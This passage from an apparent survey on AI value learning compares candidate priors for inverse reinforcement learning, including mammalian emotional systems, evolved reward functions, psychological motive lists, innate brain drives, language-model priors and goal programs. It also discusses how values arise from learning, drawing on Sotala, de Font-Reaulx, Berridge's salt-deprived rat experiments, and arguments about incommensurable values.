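Sarma, Hay and Safron recognise that a prior is only as reliable as the research behind it. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, they note that systematic attempts to repeat published studies have had very low success rates in several fields, and they propose an organised effort to find and repeat the key results on which a neuropsychology of human values would rest. Since nobody can repeat every study, they suggest looking for "linchpin" results, whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of work, starting with the findings behind the rival theories of emotion. For disagreements too broad for one experiment to settle, they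 propose workshops and structured discussions.

By late 2018, Sarma and colleagues had opened a project on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share plans and data, and were collecting suggestions for studies to replicate. They hoped to choose studies by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and revise their views after seeing the others' answers. It is unclear whether the project replicated any studies.

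The experiments on rats without a neocortex would have been good candidates for replication because they are central to the claim that the seven systems do not need the neocortex, the reported groups are small, and the measures are simple to repeat. Panksepp's group did confirm an earlier finding that such rats still play, but a test by researchers with no stake in the theory, using methods fixed in advance, would do more to answer Barrett.

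### What the proposal leaves out

Even if all these findings held up, a programmer could not yet use Sarma and Hay's proposal. It contains no formula for turning a drive into rewards, no weights for predicting what Ruth would do when CARE conflicts with FEAR, and no experiment comparing a learner that has the mammalian prior with one that doesn't. The later papers on replication and on simulating simple nervous systems contain no learner either.

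Nobody appears to have built one since. The nearest successor is a research agenda, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which considers using reinforcement learning and IRL to infer the brain's reward function. It starts from the discovery that dopamine cells signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. This result connects brain activity to the mathematics of reinforcement learning more directly than Panksepp's categories do. The agenda also notes that the brain's primary rewards interact in complex ways, so even a complete list of them would not show how they combine.

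*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what a more formal version could look like, although its framework does not depend on mammalian motives. Each value v has a function A_v that scores how far something in the domain, such as an action, promotes or demotes v. A person's value system combines these judgements according to how important each value is to that person. Sarma and Hay have named seven values, but they have not written a function for any of them or said how important each one is to anyone.

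## Comparing other starting models

Sarma and Hay take their starting assumptions from the emotional circuits of mammals. A designer could instead start from what evolution selects for, from psychologists' lists of human motives, from the reward systems of the human brain, or from what people write and invent.

### Survival and reproduction

A robot could start by assuming that people value what evolution selects for, since evolution produced the motives they are born with. In the crudest version, it assumes that Ruth values her own survival and having as many surviving descendants as possible. This assumption cannot explain why she takes contraceptive pills, and a robot that acted on it might hide her pills.

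Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain mathematically why an evolved creature's rewards should differ from its fitness, meaning its success at surviving and reproducing. They start with an agent A that learns from rewards, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life history h. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness:

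r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h), where h is the life of agent A when it learns from r in a randomly drawn environment

The agent never receives F. It only receives r, and F decides which r is best.

In their first experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

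| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward function that copied fitness, with a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Penalising hunger as well helped, but many other reward functions still did better, and all of them gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. The best thirst penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. When reward functions made relieving thirst too attractive, the agent did not eat often enough.

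The thirst penalty helps because the agent has only one lifetime to learn. If it is rewarded only for eating, it has to discover by trial and error that a drink in another corner, several steps earlier, made the meal possible. This connection is hard to notice because thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. If the food is five steps from the water, the agent can still eat when it arrives on at most 59% of trips (0.9⁵). With an inborn dislike of thirst, the agent doesn't need to discover that connection. It still has to learn where the water is, because the location changes between environments.

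The second experiment put the food in boxes, and the food escaped if the agent did not eat it just after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant to a hungry agent than a closed one. Agents with this reward function opened boxes throughout the first half, even though the boxes were empty, and were ready when the food appeared. Agents whose rewards tracked fitness started learning about boxes only when the food appeared. An observer of the first half would have called the successful agents curious or playful.

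Rewards of this kind persist when circumstances change. People probably like sugar because their ancestors rarely found much of it, and Ruth still likes cake even on a street with a cake shop. Her goal is the cake, or perhaps her health, not her ancestors' reproductive success.

This framework gives a designer a reason to expect that people value exploration and play for their own sake. To calculate reward values from it, the designer would need to know the environments in which people evolved, because the environment affects which rewards evolve. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), which simulated births and deaths in a population, found that rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful. Scarcer food that moved from time to time led to smaller rewards for movement, and the rewards for less important foods were unstable. The designer would also need to know how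 people learn, because r* is optimal only for a particular agent A.

Evolution cannot remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, either. Fitness depends on what an animal does, so natural selection would not favour a planner and its rewards over the same pair with both reversed, which produces the same behaviour. Singh and colleagues avoid the ambiguity only by stipulating that the agent seeks reward.

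### Lists of motives from psychology

Psychologists have tried to list human motives directly. In *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021) note that there are many such lists and no consensus on which motives to include or how many.

The psychologist Douglas Kenrick's "fundamental motives" framework starts from the threats and opportunities that people faced repeatedly during evolution. *Fundamental Motives Illuminate a Broad Range of Individual and Cultural Variations* lists seven motives: self-protection, disease avoidance, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and caring for kin. When circumstances activate a motive, it directs what a person thinks about and does. A robot that used this list should expect Ruth's priorities to change with her situation. She may care most about safety on a dark street and about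 company at a party an hour later.

*Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports survey answers about seven social motives from 15,915 people in 42 countries. The first wave ran from 2016 to 2019 and the second from April to November 2020, during the pandemic. Nineteen countries took part in both. A robot could use such data to start with different weights on these motives for people in different countries. But the average ages in the two waves were 24 and 29, and more than 60% of the participants were women. The researchers told PsyPost that they still had to find out why people in different places prioritize different motives. The questionnaire also asked only about those seven motives, so it cannot show whether people have others.

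Robert Aunger and Val Curtis, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, tried to deduce a complete list. *The Anatomy of Motivation* starts from the ways in which people depend on their surroundings and on one another, and derives eight needs: to have descendants and keep them alive, to keep the body intact, to avoid outside threats, to build up sexual, environmental and social capital, and to acquire the skills of survival and of reproduction. From these needs they derive 15 motives:

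- Hunger, Comfort, Fear and Disgust;
- Lust, Attract, Love and Nurture;
- Hoard and Create;
- Curiosity and Play;
- Affiliate, Status and Justice.

Their claim that this list is necessary and sufficient is stronger than the evidence for it. According to Neuroscience News, a later analysis of 510 British residents' answers to 150 questionnaire items isolated all 15 motives. But the researchers had the 15 motives in mind from the start. If some items are about food and others are about fairness, the answers will probably form separate groups whether or not the brain has a separate system for each.

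The list of 15 motives has an advantage for a value learner because it includes hunger and comfort, which Panksepp's seven systems leave out. Eight of the 15 correspond roughly to Kenrick's seven motives, while Hunger, Comfort, Hoard, Create, Curiosity, Play and Justice have no obvious counterpart in Kenrick's list. Neither of these two lists has a separate entry for anger, although some of Panksepp's best evidence is for his RAGE system. Panksepp's list leaves out disgust and status.

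Given this disagreement, a designer should probably combine the lists and give the doubtful entries low probabilities. The robot may need a few extra observations to rule out an unnecessary entry, but a missing motive has a prior of zero, which no observation can raise. The combined list would still be vague. The robot could not tell from the entry "status" whether Ruth wants a promotion or the respect of her chess club, or how much sleep she would give up for either.

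### Reward systems read from the brain

We could also try to infer a person's rewards from their brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a research agenda, considers how to infer the brain's loss functions. A loss function computes a number that a learning system adjusts itself to reduce, and a reward with its sign reversed is one example. But many loss functions have nothing to do with what a person wants. If part of Ruth's visual cortex learns to predict what she will see next, its loss measures prediction error, and knowing that loss would not help us infer whether she wants coffee.

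Researchers can train artificial neural networks on various tasks and check which network's internal activity best predicts brain recordings. A good match suggests that the brain learns in a similar way. The agenda reports that these "brain scores" have stagnated, and that the method may be too insensitive to pick out an exact loss function. IRL is the other main option, but it works only in small, simple environments and under assumptions that probably do not hold for people. Few researchers have combined it with brain recordings. The agenda also lists identifiability as an obstacle, because different loss functions can fit the same recordings. Someone would still have to decide which signals count as wanting, as with Alice's poker hand.

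Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, tries instead to work out from existing neuroscience what kind of reward function the brain must have. He divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem" includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and begins life in a random state. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows genetically specified rules. These include innate drives, such as that eating when hungry is good and pain is bad, which Byrnes treats as roughly equivalent to a reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work "a remarkable synthesis" of the literature.

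*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes's May 2026 preprint, addresses how innate reactions become connected to learned concepts, a problem that lists of motives leave out. Ruth's genes cannot refer to her husband, or to an insult in English, because her brain forms those concepts only after birth. Yet an insult reliably makes her angry, so something must connect the concept to the reaction. Byrnes proposes that the superior colliculus detects a few crude visual cues from birth, that the amygdala learns which thoughts go with the innate reactions, and that the brainstem helps by directing attention and adjusting the speed of learning.

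Byrnes thinks that a single circuit is responsible for both compassion and spite. *Social drives 1* splits the circuit's output into four rewards. Roughly, they are pleasure at a friend's happiness (Sympathy Reward), at a friend's good opinion (Approval Reward), at an enemy's misfortune (Schadenfreude Reward) and at annoying an enemy (Provocation Reward). A robot would get more information from these four rewards than from the word "affiliation". It would predict that Ruth will be pleased when her husband is happy, but that she might be annoyed when someone she hates is happy.

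Approval Reward has the most to explain, since Byrnes uses it to account for much of status-seeking and obedience to social norms. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that people punish even harmless violations, such as bad taste in clothes. Approval might keep such a custom going, but some other motive must have started it. Byrnes replied with a two-step account, in which social patterns first arise from non-social causes. In a discussion under *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he attributed the pursuit of prestige mainly to Approval Reward and that of dominance to a different drive, which he had mostly not examined. The distinction is useful because a robot should treat a man who wants admiration differently from one who wants obedience. But these refinements came from argument, and Byrnes calls the theory a sketch. An experiment showing that the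 two pursuits vary independently and involve activity in different circuits would be much better evidence.

If the theory is right, it also suggests where to separate the reward function from the planner. The Steering Subsystem supplies the rewards, and the Learning Subsystem learns, imperfectly, how to get them. This would rule out both a planner that ignores rewards and one that minimizes them. But this separation assumes that innate rewards are what people value. A robot that counted only innate rewards would bring cigarettes to a smoker who wants to quit, because nicotine is innately rewarding and his wish to quit depends on what he has learned about cancer.

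### Language models as priors

People also write about what they value. Language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, and researchers have begun to use them to supply starting assumptions for IRL.

In *Masked IRL* (2025), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use a language model to identify which details of a scene matter. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. The simulated people have 242 different preferences, each a combination of wanting, avoiding or ignoring five features, such as closeness to the laptop. Given an instruction like "stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the relevant numbers. Training then penalises any reward function whose output changes when an irrelevant number changes. The method worked well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. A standard method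 that also received the instruction needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average.

When the instruction was only "stay away" or "table", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to infer the intended meaning, and was right 76.4% of the time. A variant that deleted every number the model judged irrelevant did badly, probably because demonstrations could not restore a number deleted by mistake. A prior of zero has the same problem. The penalty is safer because enough demonstrations can outweigh it. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the method reduced the loss from acting on the learned rewards by 44.8% compared with the standard method.

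The robot can know that the laptop matters without knowing whether the person wants the mug near it or far away. In this method, it learns this preference from the instruction and the demonstrations. It interprets the demonstrations by assuming that the person is noisily rational, so a person who systematically did the opposite of what they wanted would mislead it.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the whole reward function as a short computer program. The model drafts several programs from demonstrations. A search procedure scores each draft by whether it gives high rewards to situations the expert reached and low rewards to situations a random agent reached. It then returns the failures to the language model for correction and keeps the best drafts.

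Sapora and colleagues tested this in BabyAI, a maze game with doors, keys and balls. With eight demonstrations per task, the programs could train an agent to open two doors in the right order every time. GAIL, an established method, succeeded 37% of the time with 2,000 demonstrations. On a new task, finding a matching door, the agent succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for one that received the true reward. GAIL did better at controlling a simulated humanoid, which Sapora and colleagues suspect is because language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers.

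A considerable advantage of such a program is that a designer can read it and object to it. But the scoring rule assumes that the expert succeeded. For the person who finishes a bag of crisps and regrets it, the best-scoring program would reward eating crisps when full. The language model can first discard situations that do not seem to belong to the task, but this optional step would help only if the model identified the last handful as a mistake.

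Language models can also take the place of the planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, and the robot has to infer what the person is trying to build. For each possible goal, a language model predicts what someone with that goal would do, and the robot compares the predictions with what the person did. This saves the designers from writing down a theory of human rationality, but leaves them relying on the one implicit in the language model's predictions, which they cannot inspect.

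A third use is to keep the list of hypotheses open. The system in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) adds possible goals during a conversation and removes those that seem unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. Adding goals would let a robot include Ruth's quarter of an hour with her husband as a possible goal after she mentions him. Removing undesirable goals is riskier because people have such goals, and a robot that leaves them out will misinterpret the behaviour they cause.

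People may infer goals by making quick guesses and then checking them. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) asked participants to guess which word someone was spelling with stacked letters. One model proposed a few words and then tested them against the person's actions. Its guesses overlapped with the participants' guesses by 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.31 for exact Bayesian inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposing words without testing them. The differences are small, but they favour combining guesses with checks.

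It is less clear that language models handle the evidence correctly. According to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), models without special training often fail to infer a user's hidden preferences. Training can make their choices match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but the models may still have the wrong beliefs, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice. Observers of a language model thus face the same problem as a robot watching Ruth. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gives another reason not to use a model's own choices as a stand-in for a person's.

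Even so, language models may supply normative assumptions that behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people share such assumptions about one another, and people use them whenever they write about why somebody did something. A model trained on that writing is unlikely to suggest that a hungry man eats because he hates food. But it will also have learned popular misconceptions and the views of people who write a lot. The tasks in these experiments were about mugs, mazes and building blocks, so none of them tested whether a language model's assumptions about jealousy or fairness are right.

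### Goals as small programs

People also adopt goals that no list of motives would predict. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. To study such goals, they asked people to explore a virtual child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They ended up with 98 games and translated each by hand into a small program. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score, so it is a reward function. For example, a program might give a point each time the player throws a ball from the rug into the bin.

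The games had a lot in common. Of the 126 different components in the programs, the five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the components appeared only once. The games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. A sensible prior over invented goals would therefore put most of its probability on familiar components but leave some for new components and combinations.

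Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It learned to score how human a game looks by comparing the real games with scrambled versions, then searched for new games with high scores. A hundred people rated the results without knowing which games were real. Invented games of the same general type as a real one got about the same ratings as real games. Games of a new type scored about 1.4 points lower than real ones for human-likeness on a five-point scale, so the program is better at varying the kinds of goals it has seen than at inventing new kinds. The raters often disagreed, and the margin of error allows for a difference of about 0.7 points between real games and even the invented games of familiar types.

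Davidson and colleagues suggest using these programs as a prior for inferring people's goals, but have not yet done so. Their 382 recordings of participants in the virtual room would allow a first test. Some show people playing their own games, so researchers could have a learner try to infer the rules from the play, then compare its answer with the player's description. Few value-learning experiments have such a good independent record of what someone was trying to do.

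Games are easier to write as programs than most goals because they have explicit rules. Davidson and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and suggest representing one vague goal with a range of programs. The programs also do not represent why someone adopted a goal. A robot given the rules of Wild's project could help him find an empty space, but it could not predict whether he would be pleased or disappointed if someone offered to finish the project for him.

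### How the starting models compare

The table compares these models and Sarma and Hay's on four criteria. Coverage is how many distinctively human values a model could represent. Precision is how close it comes to a reward function that a computer could use. The last column shows whether the model can exclude the degenerate explanations, in which people never err, always pursue the opposite of what they want, or want nothing.

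| Starting model | Coverage of human values | Precision | Evidence | Excludes degenerate explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammalian motives | attachment, care and play, but little that is specific to humans | names and usual feelings, no weights | good for defence and aggression, weaker for social motives | partly, for the motives listed |
| Evolutionary fitness | indirect | exact in simulations, unknown for people | simulated agents | no, unless one assumes a reward-seeking planner |
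| Psychologists' lists | includes status, justice and creating things | names, no weights | mostly questionnaires | partly, for the motives listed |
| Byrnes's innate drives | includes compassion, spite and concern for approval | proposed circuits, no numbers | a synthesis of other research | yes, if innate rewards are what people value |
| Language models | anything people write about | can produce working programs | simple tasks with known rewards | often, but without any guarantee |
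| Goal programs | invented goals, so far only games | working programs | 98 games and people's ratings | only with an assumed planner |

The models with the widest coverage are the hardest to check. A psychologist can dispute an entry on a list of 15 motives, but nobody can list all the assumptions about people built into a language model. Goal programs are easy to read, but someone had to write the first 98 by hand.

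*Residual Reward Models* (2025) comes closest to comparing starting points, although it used simulated robots and not human values. Its method starts with a rough reward function and learns a correction from preferences. When a robot arm handled objects, a rough reward from a language model gave the best results. When a four-legged robot learned to walk, it learned more slowly with the language model's reward than with a simple hand-made one. A reward based on demonstrations reached a higher score but varied more between runs. The best starting point depended on the task, which is a reason to expect that different parts of a person's values will need different starting points.

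For Ruth, a designer could take the direction of basic motives from the psychologists' and Panksepp's lists, and use a language model to suggest more specific hypotheses, for example that she gets up at seven to see her husband.

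## Adding the values that people derive by thinking and learning

A robot programmed only with the information that Ruth likes warmth, food and company would not predict that she values a flu vaccination, a pension or a place in her chess club's first team. Sarma and Hay attribute such values to human thought working on older motives, but do not describe how thought produces them. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that people come to value things that have accompanied rewards in the past. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value many things because of the results they expect from them, so an observer can infer one value from another.

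### How concepts acquire value

Economists usually treat a preference as whatever produces a person's choices, and ignore the reasons behind it. Sotala illustrates the problem with an old rule of American law that gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. When aircraft arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A robot that had learned only that landowners preferred to own the air would have sided with them against the airlines. If it had also learned why they wanted the air, perhaps for quiet and room to build, it could have worked out that a plane at 10,000 metres would hardly affect them.

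His definition of values can be set out in five steps.

1. Some situations are rewarding or unpleasant in themselves, such as eating when hungry or being in pain.
2. The brain learns a value function, so situations that tend to lead to rewards gain value too.
3. Because many situations lead to the same reward, the brain groups them under a concept. If a certain action in situation s1 brings a reward, and s2, s3, s4 and s5 are each one action away from s1, a person should develop a common concept for those four, closely related to the concept of s1.
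4. A pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which psychologists call affect, attaches to the concept and stores at least part of its value.
5. The person comes to value the concept, and the situations it covers, for their own sake.

For Ruth, s1 might be standing in front of a fresh pot of coffee. Her kitchen, the café, a colleague's office and the buffet car of a train look nothing alike, but each is one step from coffee. She might form the concept of a place to get coffee, and feel pleased to find one even when she isn't thirsty.

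Sotala's evidence for the third step comes from a program that DeepMind, an AI company, trained to play Atari video games. In Space Invaders, the program represented two screens similarly if they had similar values, even when they looked different. This shows that reinforcement learning can group situations by value, but not that people's concepts form in the same way. For the fourth step, he cites a survey of American adults in which people's feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it, independently of their general worldview. Feelings also spread from one concept to another. For example, someone who fears snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement learner likewise passes value back from a situation to the ones that precede it. These findings fit the theory, although a survey cannot show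 whether people's feelings produced their opinions or the reverse.

### Wanting, liking and the salt-deprived rats

If feelings store values, it matters which feelings do. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, defines "liking" as the pleasure of receiving a reward and "wanting" as the motivation to get it. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested how quickly wanting can change.

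Experimenters trained 12 rats in a cage where a metal lever slid out of the wall just before a tube squirted salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The rats soon turned away whenever the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of levers with tastes, the experimenters gave the rats injections that made them salt-deficient, a state none of them had ever experienced. The next day, the lever appeared without salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They ignored another lever that had never predicted anything. Once their salt levels returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

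Remembered pleasure cannot explain this, because the rats had only ever found that solution disgusting. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, propose that the brain adjusts a learned value to suit the body's present state:

wanting now = learned reward + log κ + γ × value of what comes next

Here γ is the discount factor, and κ is 1 when the body is in the same state as during learning and larger when the body needs the reward. If the learned reward is −1.3, nothing of value follows and κ rises to 5, then wanting becomes −1.3 + ln 5 ≈ 0.3, and the rat approaches the lever. Multiplying by κ would instead give −6.5 and make the lever more repulsive. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication for cases where a desire only grows or shrinks.

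Sotala uses an earlier salt experiment, reported by Tindell, Smith and colleagues in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (2009), as evidence that feelings can store a value function, since both wanting and liking changed to suit the animal's needs. But the salt experiments are weaker evidence that wanting and liking are separate. In Robinson and Berridge's study, the two changed together, with over 80% of the rats also making the mouth movements of pleasure towards the end of the lever's appearances, before they had tasted any salt.

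Drugs provide evidence that wanting and liking can separate. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned to expect sugar after two signals in a row. The first signal gave the most information about what was coming, the rats were most eager at the second, and the sugar itself gave the pleasure. Amphetamine mainly increased the brain's response to the second signal. According to *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), the brain systems for wanting are large and robust, while those for liking are smaller, more fragile and independent of dopamine. An addict can therefore want a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

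People's choices can also change without their noticing any change in their feelings. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews experiments in which people addicted to cocaine chose it over salt water at doses too low to feel. In another experiment, thirsty people saw smiling, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who had seen smiles poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who had seen neutral faces, and would pay much more for it. Those who had seen angry faces poured, drank and offered less. Neither the smile group nor the angry-face group reported any change in mood. A robot that inferred the drink's value from what these people would pay would partly be measuring the effect of the faces.

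Sotala conjectures that liking is the core of human values, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. Used as a rule for interpreting behaviour, this is another normative assumption, and it leaves out considered desires, such as a smoker's wish to quit, which Berridge distinguishes from both wanting and liking. If Ruth sits up all night with a sick friend, she may feel no urge to be there and no pleasure in it, and still be doing what, on reflection, she most wants to do.

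The rats' changing responses to salt are compatible with reward functions. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the activity of rats' dopamine cells fell below normal when the animals tasted salt, but once the animals were short of sodium, the cells responded more strongly to salt than to sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such changes by giving an ordinary reinforcement learner a drive that measures how far the body is from balance. An IRL program could also model them by including the body's needs in its description of the situation.

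Designers of an inverse reinforcement learning system would have to choose carefully which behaviour it observes. In earlier studies that Robinson and Berridge mention, salt-deficient rats did not perform actions that earned salt until they had tasted it while deficient. Someone observing those actions would have concluded that the rats had no use for salt, but would have concluded that they craved it from how they responded to the lever.

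### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx starts from a different problem, which is that nobody can demonstrate a preference about everything that matters to them. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is equally sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one in their bedroom either. He infers this from what the cousin presumably cares about, such as health, and from what scorpions do.

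His general formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value of o in itself, and the sum covers the other outcomes x that o affects. Impact is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if o does not happen, using the person's own beliefs about the probabilities.

His example is a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Ruth and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes her risk this winter is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it. The jab is worth −2 because her arm will ache.

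| | Ruth at ordinary risk | Ruth if she is immune |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value from flu, with the vaccine | 0.04 × (−100) = −4 | 0 |
| Expected value from flu, without it | 0.10 × (−100) = −10 | 0 |
| Impact of being vaccinated | +6 | 0 |
| The jab in itself | −2 | −2 |
| **Value of being vaccinated** | **4** | **−2** |

A robot can use this in both directions. If it knows that Ruth dreads flu and trusts vaccines, it can predict that she will want a flu vaccine. If it sees her get one, it can infer that she wants to avoid flu, though with less certainty, because her employer may have required it.

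The probabilities have to describe what the vaccine would cause. People who get vaccinated may be frailer than average and catch flu more often, so just comparing them with unvaccinated people would make the vaccine look harmful. The values being added also must not overlap. If the −100 already includes the wages Ruth would lose, a programmer who lists lost wages as a separate outcome will count them twice.

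Suppose an IRL program watches Ruth get vaccinated and records "being vaccinated" as rewarding in itself, with a reward of 4. It predicts her behaviour correctly this winter. But if she becomes immune, it will still book her an appointment, giving her a sore arm with no benefit. It also has no reason to warn her that a dinner guest has flu, because it hasn't learned that she minds flu. De Font-Reaulx blames the habit of treating a reward function as if it were a utility function, which gives the total value of each outcome but not the reasons for it.

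IRL can avoid this mistake. A program with flu in its model of the world can consider both the hypothesis that Ruth likes vaccines and the hypothesis that she dislikes flu. The two hypotheses predict the same behaviour until she becomes immune or a guest starts coughing, but a prior that includes a wish to be healthy would favour the second from the start. De Font-Reaulx himself notes that reinforcement learning already has tools for this, in the form of programs that plan with a model of the world. His formula also doesn't change Ruth's choice. An ordinary planner would value the winter at −6 with the vaccine and −10 without it, which is the same difference of 4.

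The formula is mainly useful for generalising. If a thousand outcomes matter to Ruth, but only ten matter to her in themselves, the robot has ten rewards to learn and can calculate the value of the other outcomes from her beliefs. This would make a short list of basic motives, such as Panksepp's or Aunger and Curtis's, far more informative than its length suggests. But the robot has so few rewards to learn only if r is zero for nearly everything else. De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that people calculate values in this way, but evidence that brains calculate expected value does not show how few things people value in themselves.

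### Where the two accounts run into difficulty

**False beliefs.** Suppose Ruth thinks her risk without the vaccine is 10%, but it is actually 5%. She values being vaccinated at 4, but given the facts it is worth −2 + 1 = −1 to her. Because de Font-Reaulx's formula separates beliefs from rewards, a robot could calculate both values. He leaves open which value the robot should act on, and describes a harder case, in which a man smokes only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health. On Sotala's account, the man's beliefs and experiences have merged into one pleasant feeling about smoking, so it is less clear what correcting the belief would change.

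People can come to value something for its own sake that they first wanted only as a means. Perhaps Ruth first drank coffee only to stay awake, and now loves the smell and the warm cup. In Sotala's scheme, some concepts lose their appeal when they stop leading to the original reward and others keep it, but he gives no rule for predicting which. De Font-Reaulx's formula can represent the result as a positive r for coffee, but does not explain how r changed. A robot that assumed r was still zero would offer Ruth a caffeine pill instead. It could test that assumption by serving her decaffeinated coffee for a month, although she might keep drinking it out of habit.

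**Inner conflict.** In the Less Is More test, a child points at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A learner that looked only at the outcome would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. De Font-Reaulx's formula assigns pointing at the five a lower value than pointing at the two, based on the child's own beliefs, so it has to be combined with a planner that makes the mistake. Sotala suggests that separate parts of the mind pursue short-term and long-term rewards, but concedes that his framework does not yet explain why people act against their own aims.

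People can have desires about their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Sotala can represent the second desire as an unpleasant feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user. De Font-Reaulx's formula can treat "still craving this next year" as an outcome with a negative value. Either way, the robot records both desires, but nothing gives the second authority over the first.

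Sotala proposes that the robot resolve such conflicts by predicting what the person would decide after thinking about each side in turn. He admits that the result could depend on the order, because an intuition that is overruled once may be weaker the next time. He would also let the robot nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided that they approve of the change by their present values. This is a weak safeguard, because a robot that has nudged someone for years will have helped to shape the values by which they judge. He also says that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so it cannot yet be tested against the choices of real people.

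### One reward function or several

Both accounts reduce whatever Ruth cares about to a single number for each outcome. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no single number can represent everything she cares about. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common measure can rank them. A function that gives every outcome a number ranks all the outcomes. If Berlin is right, anyone who writes such a function must choose arbitrary weights, change the ranking from one occasion to the next, or leave some values out. The objection also applies to a robot that is uncertain which reward function a person has, because its design still assumes that the person has one.

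Suppose Ruth must choose between a job abroad, which scores 8 for her career and 3 for her family, and staying at home, which scores 4 and 7. The two scales have no common unit. She may have no preference and still not regard the options as equal. If she did regard them as equal, a small pay rise would make her prefer the job, but she may still have no preference after the rise.

Standard methods of collecting data hide incomparable preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers usually make people choose between two options without letting them say the options are incomparable. A fully rational person can then look irrational. For instance, Ruth might choose home over the job half the time, and home over the job with a pay rise half the time, but choose the job with the rise over the job without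 it nineteen times in twenty. Under noisy rationality with a constant β, the first two results imply that all three options have equal value, so she should choose the job with the rise over the job without it only half the time.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that behaviour cannot reveal a person's values when a choice is hard because the person has no preference. Ruth's pattern suggests that this is slightly too strong. The right set of questions can show that a single reward function with constant error does not fit her answers, though not why, since she might have one reward function and be more accurate when two options differ only in pay.

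The usual reply to Spizzirri is to keep several rewards separate. The robot scores each option on every value, and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. This gives a partial ordering, in which some pairs of options are unranked. Spizzirri accepts that a robot can represent values this way, but objects that it must eventually act, and must then use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale.

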